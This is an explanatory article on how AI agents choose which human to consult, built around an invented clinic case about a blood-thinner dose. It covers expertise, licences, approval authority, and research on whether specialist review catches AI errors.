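# How AI agents consult human experts: expertise, licences and authority to approve

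## What it means for an AI agent to consult a person

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks of several steps and can act through tools, such as by searching files, sending messages, updating a database or making a payment. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent in this sense. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, found no consensus on a definition, but noted that agents usually plan to some degree and act over several steps toward a goal that a user has set. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, treat an agent as a combination of a language model, the software around it, the environment in which it acts, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. On this view, how well a model reasons is separate from what it has permission to do, so a weak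 model may hold broad credentials.

Somebody has to decide where an agent's permission stops, and the agent can turn to a person when it reaches that limit. A consultation is a request from an agent to a person for advice, information or a decision. The person who receives and answers the request is the reviewer. An escalation is a consultation in which the agent hands over the decision itself.

In an invented example, a clinic uses an agent to handle patients' messages. One evening, a patient who takes a blood thinner sends in the result of a routine blood test. The result is below the range set by the patient's doctor, and the agent proposes a higher dose. Too much of the drug can cause dangerous bleeding and too little can let a clot form, so raising the dose and waiting both carry a risk. In this example, the law allows only licensed clinicians to change doses, and the clinic has configured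 the agent to stop and consult someone before any prescription changes.

### Information, advice, permission and handing over

The agent could consult a person in several ways at this point. It could ask for information, such as whether the patient missed any doses last week, which the patient can answer without medical training. It could ask for advice on whether a result like this justifies a higher dose, and how much higher. It could ask for permission, a yes or no to the one change it has proposed. Or it could hand the decision over to a clinician, who would be responsible for the outcome and might order another test instead.

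Existing software covers part of this range. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, its Claude agents stop for a person when they need permission to use a tool, for example to delete files, or when they have clarifying questions, which they present as multiple choice. Both kinds of request go through the same function in the developer's application, and the agent waits for it to return an answer. The application normally shows the request to its user, but a company that wants someone else to answer can connect its own approval system.

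*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) separates advice from permission in a five-level scale of user roles, which runs from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. In its running example, an agent writes a report on the economic effects of generative AI. The agent may ask a user acting as consultant what the report should achieve, but it asks an approver only to confirm the format it has picked. The difference matters more in the clinic, where a reviewer who can only approve or reject a proposed dose may never consider whether something other than the dose explains the test result.

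Doctors make similar distinctions when they work with each other, and they use the word "consultation" more narrowly. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) policy statement *Consultations, Referrals, and Transfers of Care* (2019) defines three arrangements. In a consultation, one physician asks another for an advisory opinion, weighs it against other considerations, such as the patient's preferences, and treats the patient. In a referral, the accepting physician manages one or more of the patient's conditions and is accountable for that care plan. In a transfer of care, the accepting physician takes over responsibility for the patient's care as a whole.

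This scheme assumes that one physician is asking another, which is not true when an agent asks. Advice is enough only when it reaches somebody entitled to act on it. Suppose a haematologist, a specialist in blood disorders, gives the clinic's agent an advisory opinion and the agent then raises the dose. The haematologist only advised, and the agent has no licence to decide, so no clinician has made the decision.

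### The human in the loop

Companies and regulators tend to call all of these arrangements "human in the loop". Strictly, the phrase means that a person must act before the system's work takes effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with a human on the loop, who monitors the system and intervenes in exceptional cases, and a human over the loop, who sets objectives and reviews overall performance. The clinic has a human in the loop, because the dose does not change until someone answers.

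*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the phrase more broadly, for any approach in which people give feedback, validate output, make decisions or label data. It traces the phrase to separate traditions. In aviation, the person prevents unintended harm; in the debate on autonomous weapons, the person authorises consequential actions; and in machine learning, the person's responses become training data. These roles require different knowledge and standing. The user of a modern agent takes on all of them, and Mitchell and her co-authors point out that effective oversight would require this user to assess each decision as an expert in the task.

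Others object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) cite a typical definition that requires human input only "at some level", which they consider too vague to mean much in practice. They would rather have an account of who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether the intervention has any effect. In TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, Dan Leiva, founder of an AI advisory firm, similarly argues that companies need to name a person who is responsible for the decision and can object without penalty.

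Consulting a person raises four separate questions: whether to ask, whom to ask, what to send, and what the answer permits the agent to do. A rule that requires a human in the loop settles whether to ask, but not whom to ask.

Much of the research on agents focuses on whether to ask. In a typical rule from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent escalates when the estimated chance of success is too low, the action is irreversible or the cost exceeds a limit. The formula has no term for the person being consulted. In the blood thinner example, it could stop the agent, but the clinic would still have to work out whom to call.

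The same gap appears in testing, where agents do not have to choose whom to ask. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted three to five obstacles in each of 300 programming and database tasks: a missing fact, an ambiguous request or a contradiction. Agents could call a tool to ask a human. On the database tasks, the best of the four models tested, Claude Opus 4.6, solved about 91% within three attempts when it had all the information, and under 40% when it had to notice the gaps and ask. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the scores are dated. In the test, a single language model with access to every answer played the human. It supplied the missing fact when a question addressed one of the obstacles and replied "irrelevant question" otherwise. An agent could fail by not asking or by asking badly, but not by asking the wrong person.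 *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds limits on a reviewer's time, with several agents competing for it, but it also has only one reviewer.

There is more practical guidance on what an agent should send. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) proposes a "Consultation Request Pack", a structured bundle that an agent prepares when it cannot proceed without human input. The engineer who answers it may be the person who started the task or a specialist, and the answer becomes part of the project's permanent record. IMDA advises companies to keep approval requests short and clear and to avoid long logs or raw data. The right length depends on the reader. The patient's own doctor may need only the new test result and the proposed dose, but a haematologist who has never met the patient would also need to know why the patient takes the drug, what else they take and how earlier doses worked.

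A bare "yes" can permit more than one thing. Anthropic lists six possible replies to an agent that wants to use a tool. A person can approve the action, approve it with changes, approve it and have the software save the approval, reject it, suggest an alternative, or redirect the agent entirely. A saved approval lets matching actions go ahead without a prompt next time. If the clinic's system worked this way, a doctor who meant to allow one increase for one patient might create a standing permission for similar increases. The right to approve a single dose does not automatically include the right to make such a rule.

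An agent also needs to know whom to ask. Feng and his co-authors define the user as whoever issued the initial request, and their agents consult that user. They want an agent to know what expertise its user can contribute, which would improve the questions without changing who receives them. The oversight section of IMDA's first version, from January 2026, covers when an agent needs approval, what form approval should take and how to train the people who give it, but not who those people should be. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) includes who is qualified to perform oversight among the fundamental questions that still need answers. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of the literature on running AI systems in practice, also lists the choice of reviewer as an open question.

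*Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) considers who could oversee AI and concludes that anyone with the necessary skills could, including domain experts such as doctors and judges. Under *Article 26* of the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". This duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment had postponed the Act's high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. Even when it applies, a standard for the people who oversee a system will not determine which of them should handle a particular decision at a given time. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed design for running agents in organisations, addresses that choice more directly. It treats people's expertise, workload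 and availability as resources to schedule, and it leaves the organisation to define who can approve what, arguing that software cannot create accountability that nobody has assigned.

### Five people who could answer

In the invented clinic, five people could receive the request about the blood thinner.

The dermatologist on call is awake and holds a licence in the patient's state. A licence is legal permission from a state or professional body to practise a profession in a particular place, within a set range of acts. The dermatologist's licence may well cover adjusting blood thinners, but the dermatologist last did so years ago. The dermatologist is also on call only for skin complaints, and the clinic has not authorised them to change other doctors' prescriptions.

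Expertise is competence in the matter that needs a decision, which here means current knowledge of this drug and practice in dosing it. A haematologist in another state who adjusts these doses every working day has that expertise, but has no licence where the patient lives and no role at the clinic.

A local haematologist has the same knowledge and the right licence, but lacks approval authority, the right to say yes to a particular action on behalf of the organisation or person who granted it. Neither the patient nor the clinic has asked the haematologist to take part in this patient's care.

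The clinic manager has authority to approve budgets, but not the new dose. Authority covers particular kinds of action, and seniority does not extend it to others. This limit is easy to miss in software. If the clinic has registered the manager as the approver for everything the agent does, the system will release the new dose when the manager clicks, just as it would an order for printer paper. Zhu and Cai distinguish the source of legitimate authority from the operator who carries out an approval on its behalf, and a system that records only the click loses that distinction.

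Finally, the patient's own doctor knows the drug, holds the licence and has authority over the prescription, but is off duty until morning and cannot be reached. Availability means that a person can receive the request and answer it before the decision has to take effect. It is a practical condition rather than a qualification, because being reachable is no reason to trust someone's judgement on a dose.

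| Person (invented example) | Expertise in this drug | Licence in this state | Authority over this dose | Available this evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist on call | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Haematologist in another state | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Local haematologist | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Clinic manager | No | No | No, budgets only | Yes |
| Patient's own doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

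The entries describe these particular people, and no one could have filled them in from job titles alone. Another dermatologist might have spent the past year managing blood thinners. The AAFP raises a related objection to mandatory hospital consultations based on specialty or department without regard to individual capabilities.

Nobody in the table can properly approve the higher dose this evening. The agent can still ask the patient about missed doses and get an opinion from the local haematologist for the patient's doctor to read. If someone at the clinic is authorised to bring in outside doctors, a phone call could give the local haematologist authority over this one decision, provided the haematologist agrees. A phone call can't give the dermatologist recent practice with the drug, and a licence in a new state requires that state's permission. The patient's own doctor will be back in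 the morning and can decide then, if the dose can wait that long. The agent needs someone with clinical expertise to judge tonight whether it can.

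## Expertise and how a system can know who has it

The table of five people at the clinic lists expertise as yes or no. A real system would have to work out those entries from evidence, using a definition of expertise that someone can check.

Expertise in a kind of decision is how reliably a person gets it right. Researchers who study learning to defer, in which a system learns which cases to keep and which to pass to a person, write this as a probability. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) uses P(m = y | x), the chance that the person's answer m matches the correct answer y in a case x. In the standard method, the system passes a case to the person when that chance is at least as high as the chance that its own best answer is right. The probability depends on the case, so the same person can be an expert in one decision and a novice in another.

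Seniority and job title often stand in for expertise, but they are not the same as expertise. *Expert and competent non-expert visual cues during simulated diagnosis in intensive care* acknowledges that only a measure of performance can separate expertise from experience, but sorts its 18 doctors into experts and non-experts by job position. In the marketing newsletter chiefmartec, Scott Brinker contrasts an intern who ticks a box in 15 seconds with a "20-year domain expert" who spends 45 minutes on a hard decision. Both count as a human in the loop, as he says, but 20 years in a field do not establish how often someone's decisions are correct.

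General intelligence is also a poor guide to who has expertise in a particular subject. In *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use* (Bower, Han and colleagues, 2024), people answered 73% of trivia questions correctly in two categories they had picked as their strongest, and 57% in two that the researchers assigned at random. The same people answered both sets, so differences in general ability cannot explain the gap. Skill at checking AI output is separate from subject expertise, since a doctor who would choose the right dose unaided may still approve a wrong one that an agent proposes.

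### How narrowly to define a kind of decision

For the blood thinner, "doctor" is too broad a category because it includes dermatologists. "Cardiologist" is better, since many cardiologists prescribe these drugs, but one who spends most days implanting pacemakers may rarely adjust a dose. "Adjusts this class of drug every week" fits the decision most closely.

A simulation by Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, happens to illustrate the problem with defining expertise in broad categories. Their artificial experts sorted images into ten classes. Each expert was always right on eight classes and always wrong on the other two, for an overall accuracy of about 80%. A system that had only this overall figure would keep sending these experts cases they were certain to get wrong.

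Real skills are less clearly bounded, but they can be surprisingly narrow. *Differences between and within individuals, and subprocesses of face cognition* reports that skill on one face-recognition test carried over only modestly to others, and that even people with similar overall scores had quite different strengths.

Narrow categories also cause problems. Each one contains fewer past decisions to judge a person by, and some will have no available reviewer. The system also has to classify the case before anyone competent has looked at it. The patient's low test result could come from missed doses, another medicine or a laboratory mistake, and a system that files it under "dose adjustment" has already assumed part of the answer. A sensible compromise is to split a category only where people who are good at one part are often bad at the other and the resulting mistakes would matter.

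### Credentials, roles and reputation

A system can draw on seven kinds of evidence about a person's expertise.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it fails | How fast it goes stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Meeting a standard on a given date | Covers a broad field; a pass hides differences in skill | Over years, faster without practice |
| Role | The work an organisation has assigned | Reflects promotion and staffing as well as skill | As soon as the person changes jobs |
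| Self-declared skills | What people believe about themselves | People differ in confidence and neglect their profiles | From the last update |
| Past work and documents | Association with a topic | Writing about a subject differs from deciding well | Old files stay searchable after the person moves on |
| Nomination by colleagues | Reputation | Follows status | Slowly; a reputation can outlast the skill |
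| Test cases | Accuracy on cases with known answers | Short tests are noisy and may not resemble the work | Over months or years, or when practice changes |
| Recorded decisions with known outcomes | Accuracy in actual work | Few cases, missing outcomes, other causes of success or failure | Within hours for fatigue, over years for skill |

A directory of experts that stores only certificates leaves out exam scores, which are more informative. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, followed 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors in the United States. Patients of doctors in the top quarter of exam scores had 8% lower seven-day mortality than patients of those in the bottom quarter. Abulela, Jurich and colleagues (2025), in *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*,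 found a similar pattern for the US medical licensing exam among 1,744 physicians in Pennsylvania. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 6% lower odds of death in hospital, while board certification made no significant difference to mortality. Earlier research on certification and heart-attack deaths, reviewed in *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine*, gave mixed results.

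These are associations, and both studies involved researchers from the organisations behind the exams. Gray is a researcher at the board that runs the certification exam, according to ABIM's *Certification Exam Scores for New Doctors are Associated with Fewer Deaths*, and Abulela's study came from within the National Board of Medical Examiners, which controls the licensing exam data. Seven-day mortality in Gray's study was 3.5%, so an 8% reduction means about three fewer deaths per thousand hospital stays. That matters to a health system but is little help in choosing between two doctors. Gray's doctors had all finished training within about three years, so the study cannot show how long a score stays informative.

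The evidence on experience and rank is mixed. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, which asked 76 people about the Great Barrier Reef, found no clear difference in accuracy by title, age or employer. In *Diagnostic accuracy differences in detecting wound maceration between humans and artificial intelligence*, a relevant formal qualification and confidence in one's own diagnoses predicted accuracy, but years of work did not. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment*, on grading herbal medicines, found that people with longer careers judged more accurately, while education made no detectable difference.

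Feedback may explain some of this variation. Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) note in *Expert Status and Performance* that experience improves judgement in fields such as weather forecasting, where people soon learn whether they were right. Years of adjusting blood thinners may therefore count for more than years of work whose results come late or never, because the next blood test helps show the doctor whether the dose worked.

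Burgman and colleagues also tested directly whether reputation predicts accuracy. In six workshops, 123 people from medicine, ecology and related fields introduced themselves, rated how well they and everyone else would do on factual questions from their own field, and then answered five to ten of them. Self-ratings and colleagues' ratings matched closely, with correlations from 0.68 to 0.94, and the ratings generally rose with experience. But none of the twelve correlations between colleagues' ratings and accuracy was statistically significant.

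This doesn't prove that reputation is worthless. The workshops had 13 to 25 people each, few enough to miss a modest relationship, and nine of the twelve correlations were in the expected direction, with higher-rated people closer to the truth. But Gray's much larger study had a similar result to Burgman's. The ratings that doctors received at the end of their training were unrelated to any of the patient outcomes.

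When a directory combines self-ratings, endorsements and years of service, the three can agree because they all largely reflect status. Self-ratings may work better for comparing one person's knowledge of different subjects than for comparing people with each other. Bower's trivia players made the first kind of comparison when they picked their strongest categories.

### From finding documents to measuring decisions

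Organisations had to work out who had what expertise long before AI agents existed. Early "yellow pages" systems relied on employees to describe their own skills, and the profiles were often missing or out of date. Researchers turned to what people produced at work, such as email, reports and software code. *Evaluating Expertise Recommendations* (McDonald, 2001) compared the suggestions of one such system, the Expertise Recommender, with coworkers' ratings. The coworkers generally agreed with the suggestions, and the system did better than comparable ones.

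The US standards institute NIST turned expert finding into a public competition. According to NIST's *Overview* of the 2006 enterprise track, this series of search experiments began in 2005 and produced the first test collection for the task. The collection held about 331,000 documents from the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets web standards, and systems had to return a list of people for each of 50 topics. For the 2008 round, staff who answer public enquiries at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, helped develop the topics, according to NIST's *Overview* of that round.

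Most of these methods measured how strongly a person was associated with a topic, much as a search engine ranks documents. *Integrating Contextual Factors into Topic-centric Retrieval Models* (2008) argues that people looking for an expert also weigh other factors. Association can also be badly misleading, since a nurse who emails colleagues every week to ask how to dose a blood thinner would rank high as an expert on that drug. A ranking that matches coworkers' opinions can still have this problem, because those opinions measure reputation.

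Reading what someone wrote is a better guide to their expertise than counting topic words, but readers still make mistakes. Bower and colleagues showed people short image descriptions by two writers and asked which writer knew more about the subject. They chose correctly 65% of the time with one description from each writer and 74% with twelve. Those who knew little about the subject tended to credit specific details even when they were false. Software that ranks employees by their writing could make the same mistake when it cannot check the content.

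Test cases come closer to the definition of expertise, because someone already knows the answers. They need to resemble the real work, and there need to be enough of them. Bower and colleagues calculated that two people's scores on half of a 30-question test would correctly predict which of them scored higher on the other half only 79% of the time.

Current research estimates a reviewer's skill from their decisions. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) studies a pool of experts that changes over time. In one image-sorting test, it treated three groups of human labellers as three experts and added a small penalty for each consultation. The system learned when to ask, and had higher accuracy and a lower combined penalty for errors and consultations than the comparison method.

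Mou and colleagues track how one reviewer's accuracy changes during a working session. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system learns how a person's accuracy usually varies, monitors recent results and handles more cases itself when accuracy drops. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy followed an exaggerated version of the decline that another study had measured over a working week. A standard score for separating patients with and without a finding, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, rose from 0.792 to 0.837.

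In a separate image test, most of the gain came from knowing the usual pattern. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 percentage points. Feedback helped more when the expert departed from the pattern, but the system receives it only for cases it sends to the expert. If it stops consulting a tired reviewer, it may never detect that the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues also warn that an employer could use such records to monitor individual workers, and want the records used only to decide who gets a case.

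Outcomes from real work are also an imperfect measure of a reviewer's expertise, because the reviewer is only one of their causes. In Abulela's data, differences between physicians accounted for about 5% of the variation in patients' likelihood of dying, and differences between hospitals for about 12%. *The Effect of Feedback on Surgeon Performance* describes an analysis of 2,724 physicians in which measures of individual outcomes had a median reliability of 0.1, on a scale where 1 means the recorded differences contain no noise.

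### What 20 correct decisions can show

Suppose a reviewer has decided 20 cases whose right answers are now known, and made no mistakes. If the reviewer's true error rate is e, the chance of getting 20 independent cases right is (1 − e) to the power 20. The highest error rate that still leaves at least a 5% chance of such a perfect run is:

e = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

This is a one-sided 95% upper bound. The reviewer's true error rate may be far lower, but the 20 cases cannot rule out a rate of about 14%, or one decision in seven. A single mistake in the 20 would raise the bound to about 22%.

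A well-known shortcut, the rule of three, approximates the bound by dividing 3 by the number of cases. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30; for 20 cases it gives 15%, which is slightly too high. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out that the exact formula also allows other confidence levels. At 90% confidence, the bound for 20 cases with no errors is about 11%.

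A reviewer needs 59 cases without a mistake to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on their error rate below 5%, and 299 to bring it below 1%. A system that ranks people by raw score will therefore favour newcomers with short, perfect records. A reviewer with three mistakes in 200 cases has an upper bound just under 4%, which is much stronger evidence of reliability than no mistakes in 20.

New reviewers start with no record, and building one takes time even when early results are good. *How to do it: the difficult thyroid* applies the rule of three to a new senior surgeon who must warn patients about complications that have not yet occurred in the surgeon's own practice. Ramgolam and colleagues partly address the lack of data with a system that learns patterns across many experts, then uses a few of a newcomer's past decisions to predict where that person will go wrong. In the hardest setting,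 it had 20 labelled examples for each expert. But all the experts were simulated and had overlapping skills by design, so the method has not been tested on a real newcomer whose mistakes are unlike anyone else's.

Evidence of expertise in rare conditions can become outdated before enough of it accumulates. A specialist who sees four cases a year needs five years to reach 20, by which time the treatment may have changed. Evidence also accumulates slowly in common work when errors are rare. *Individual surgeon mortality rates* (Harrison, Drake and colleagues, 2016) examined published death rates for surgeons in the UK. The median surgeon had 55 colon cancer operations on record, and about 3% of patients nationally died within 90 days. With 55 cases, the usual statistical check would catch only about one in five surgeons whose true death rate was three times the national figure. For thyroid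 surgery, where about 0.08% of patients died in hospital, an entire career would probably contain too few operations to reveal a rate five times the average. Harrison and colleagues conclude that a death rate within the expected range is not reliable evidence of acceptable performance, and suggest measuring more common outcomes instead.

Only decisions with known outcomes count towards the 20. If a doctor rejects the higher dose, nobody learns what it would have done. If the clinic hears about mistakes only when patients complain, the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that a decision was right. If half of all mistakes went unnoticed, 20 decisions with no recorded mistake would be compatible with an error rate of about 28%. The calculation also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones, but an agent that handles routine requests itself will send its reviewers harder cases than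 those in their records.

Where outcomes are missing, agreement with other reviewers can partly replace them. Kurvers, Herzog and colleagues (2019), in *How to detect high-performing individuals and groups*, show why for yes-or-no decisions. If one reviewer is right with probability p and a colleague with probability q, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If the colleague is right 80% of the time, a reviewer with 90% accuracy agrees with them in 74% of cases, and one with 70% accuracy in 62%. If the colleague is right only 40% of the time, the less accurate reviewer agrees with them more often, in 46% of cases compared with 42%.

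In real data, agreement with others tracked accuracy fairly well. The rank correlation between the two was 0.56 for 101 radiologists reading mammograms and 0.83 for 40 dermatologists judging skin lesions. Agreement failed as a measure of accuracy on cases that most people got wrong. A specialist who recognises a rare disorder that colleagues usually miss would score badly on agreement in the cases where the clinic needs that specialist most.

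## The argument that matching expertise is a safety requirement

Measuring expertise takes effort, and it makes an agent safer only if the choice of reviewer changes how many wrong decisions take effect. The argument that it does has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human review lowers risk only if the reviewer catches more errors than they introduce.
2. Catching errors in a specialised decision depends on competence in that speciality.
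3. A mismatched review also does harm of its own, through delay, false assurance and misplaced responsibility.
4. So a system that relies on human review for safety must control who reviews.

Premise 1 is arithmetic. Premise 2 is a claim about people, and experiments on it have had mixed results.

### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose a share e of an agent's proposals are wrong. The reviewer catches a share c of the wrong proposals and replaces each with the right decision. The reviewer also overturns a share w of the correct proposals, and each of those becomes an error. The error rate after review is:

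e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The term e(1 − c) is the share of proposals that were wrong and that the reviewer missed, and (1 − e)w is the share that were correct and that the reviewer spoiled. Without review the error rate is e, so review lowers it only when ec is greater than (1 − e)w.

The table applies the formula to 1,000 decisions, with invented rates.

| Reviewer | Agent's errors | Errors missed | Correct proposals overturned | Errors after review |
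|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (c = 80%, w = 2%), e = 4% | 40 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| Mismatched (c = 20%, w = 10%), e = 4% | 40 | 32 | 96 | 128 |
| Matched (c = 80%, w = 2%), e = 1% | 10 | 2 | 20 | 22 |

The clinic has more than three times as many errors with the mismatched reviewer as with no reviewer. Most of these errors come from w. At e = 4%, the agent makes 24 correct proposals for every wrong one, so one extra percentage point of w adds as many errors as 24 extra points of c remove. A reviewer who catches few errors but rarely overturns correct proposals therefore does less harm than a confident one who often overturns them.

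Solving the inequality for e shows that review reduces errors only if the agent's error rate is above w/(c + w). This break-even point is about 2.4% for the matched reviewer and 33% for the mismatched one.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, but some may be more harmful than others. If letting a wrong dose through does k times as much harm as blocking a correct one, review reduces harm when kec is greater than (1 − e)w. At e = 1%, the matched reviewer reduces harm if k is above about 2.5.

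The effect of review also depends on which decisions reach the reviewer, because e is the error rate among those decisions, not across all of the agent's work. Suppose an agent makes ten errors in 1,000 decisions and sends the reviewer only the 50 it is least sure of, which include five of the errors. The matched reviewer would leave about two errors in those 50, so the total would fall from ten to about seven. Reviewing all 1,000 decisions would raise the total to 22.

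When e is high, review can help much more. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes from speech, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the drafts.

Strong AI also challenges premise 1, because the reviewer may have little to add. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony that developers build many AI systems to improve on the human experts who then have to oversee them. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Google's experimental medical system AMIE wrote management plans that scored at least as well as those of primary care doctors on all 15 measures. At the first visit, 95% of AMIE's plans were appropriate overall, compared with 72% of the doctors' plans.

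One experiment gives enough detail to estimate c and w. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025), 22 doctors judged videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The published counts cover 1,034 decisions made with AI support. The AI was wrong in about 15% of them. The doctors were wrong in 31% on their own and 26% with the AI's help. With its help, they were right in 36% of cases where the AI was wrong (c) and wrong in 19% of cases where it was right (w). At those rates, they would improve on the AI only if it was wrong more than a third of the time, so acting on the AI's answer alone would have produced fewer errors here.

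*Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a similar gap in a trial of GPT-4 on written diagnostic cases. Doctors had a median score of 74% without the model and 76% with it, while the model alone scored 92%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that doctors in a later trial performed modestly better with GPT-4. The AI systems in these trials are older than today's, so the gap may have grown.

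The objection succeeds against a rule that a specialist must check everything, because when the agent is accurate enough, even a good specialist adds more errors than they remove. But by the same arithmetic, anyone who does review must meet a higher standard. At e = 1% and c = 80%, review helps only if w is below about 0.8%, so a mismatched reviewer is even harder to justify.

A clinic also needs to know e for its own patients before it drops review. Sánchez describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated the model. An evaluation across 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes. Clinicians had not noticed because they saw its alerts one patient at a time.

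### Whether specialists catch more errors

*Keeping an Eye on AI* treats monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong. Signal detection theory separates how well people can tell wrong proposals from right ones from how readily they object. Telling a reviewer to be more suspicious makes them object more often but no better at telling the two apart. In the simplest version of the theory, the mismatched reviewer in the example could catch 80% of errors only by also overturning about 66% of correct proposals.

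According to premise 2, competence in the speciality helps people tell the difference. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes findings that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often, and that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. Both findings fit the premise.

Two older experiments tested the premise by giving doctors wrong advice on purpose. *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021) recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases using an X-ray, a short history and a suggested diagnosis, which was wrong in two of the cases. Human experts had prepared all the suggestions, although some were labelled as coming from AI.

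Two of the cases came with wrong advice. Among the non-radiologists, 42% got both of these cases wrong and only 17% got both right. Among the radiologists, 28% got both wrong and only 28% got both right. This means the radiologists caught about half of the wrong suggestions and the other doctors about 38%. Labelling the advice as AI or human made no significant difference to accuracy in either group.

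*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with different amounts of experience. The 27 participants classified 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was right, all three experience groups chose the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

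Several newer experiments also favour people with more training. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk. Early-stage residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate agreed with expert opinion and 45.3% when it disagreed. The rate for advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. The residents saw no images, and two radiologists decided what counted as correct.

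*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of a narrow speciality. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without, for aneurysms (bulges in an artery that can burst). In half of the scans, the AI flagged at least one aneurysm that was not there. Residents rated these spots as certainly clear 63% of the time without AI, but only 23% with it. Among general radiologists, the share fell from 60% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. Among neuroradiologists, who specialise in the brain and nervous system, it stayed at 63%. Each group had only three readers. The neuroradiologists also had the most years in radiology, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of speciality from that of general experience.

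The pattern also appears outside cancer and brain scans. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of middle-ear infections, an index of how far the AI misled people was 1.4 among medical students and 0.9 among clinicians with at least 11 years of experience. The experienced clinicians were also less likely to keep their own wrong answers when the AI was right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports that wrong AI feedback lowered students' accuracy by 9.6 percentage points, compared with 4.8 points across all participants.

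But in the Barrett's oesophagus experiment, experts did no better than non-experts. When the AI was wrong, experts reached the right answer in 33% of cases and non-experts in 37%. The two groups were about equally likely to go wrong when the AI was right. This comparison is shaky because only four of the 22 doctors in Roser and colleagues' study were experts, and the published counts attribute 27% of the decisions to experts, more than their 18% share of the group.

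The next table turns three of these experiments into estimates of c and w.

| Experiment | Reviewers | Errors caught (c) | Wrong despite correct AI (w) | Break-even AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 45% | 23% | 33% |
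| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Roser and colleagues | Non-experts | 37% | 19% | 34% |
| Roser and colleagues | Experts | 33% | 19% | 37% |

Of these six groups, only the advanced residents would improve on an AI system that was wrong in 10% of cases. However, the values of w may be too high for ordinary approval, because participants gave their own diagnosis while looking at the AI's answer, and someone who only has to accept or reject a proposal might interfere less.

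Larger bodies of evidence are also mixed. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 participants, in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*. Five studies found that experts followed AI recommendations less often than non-experts, and five found no clear relationship. Only two reported specifically that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. Only two of the 45 studies took place in real clinical settings.

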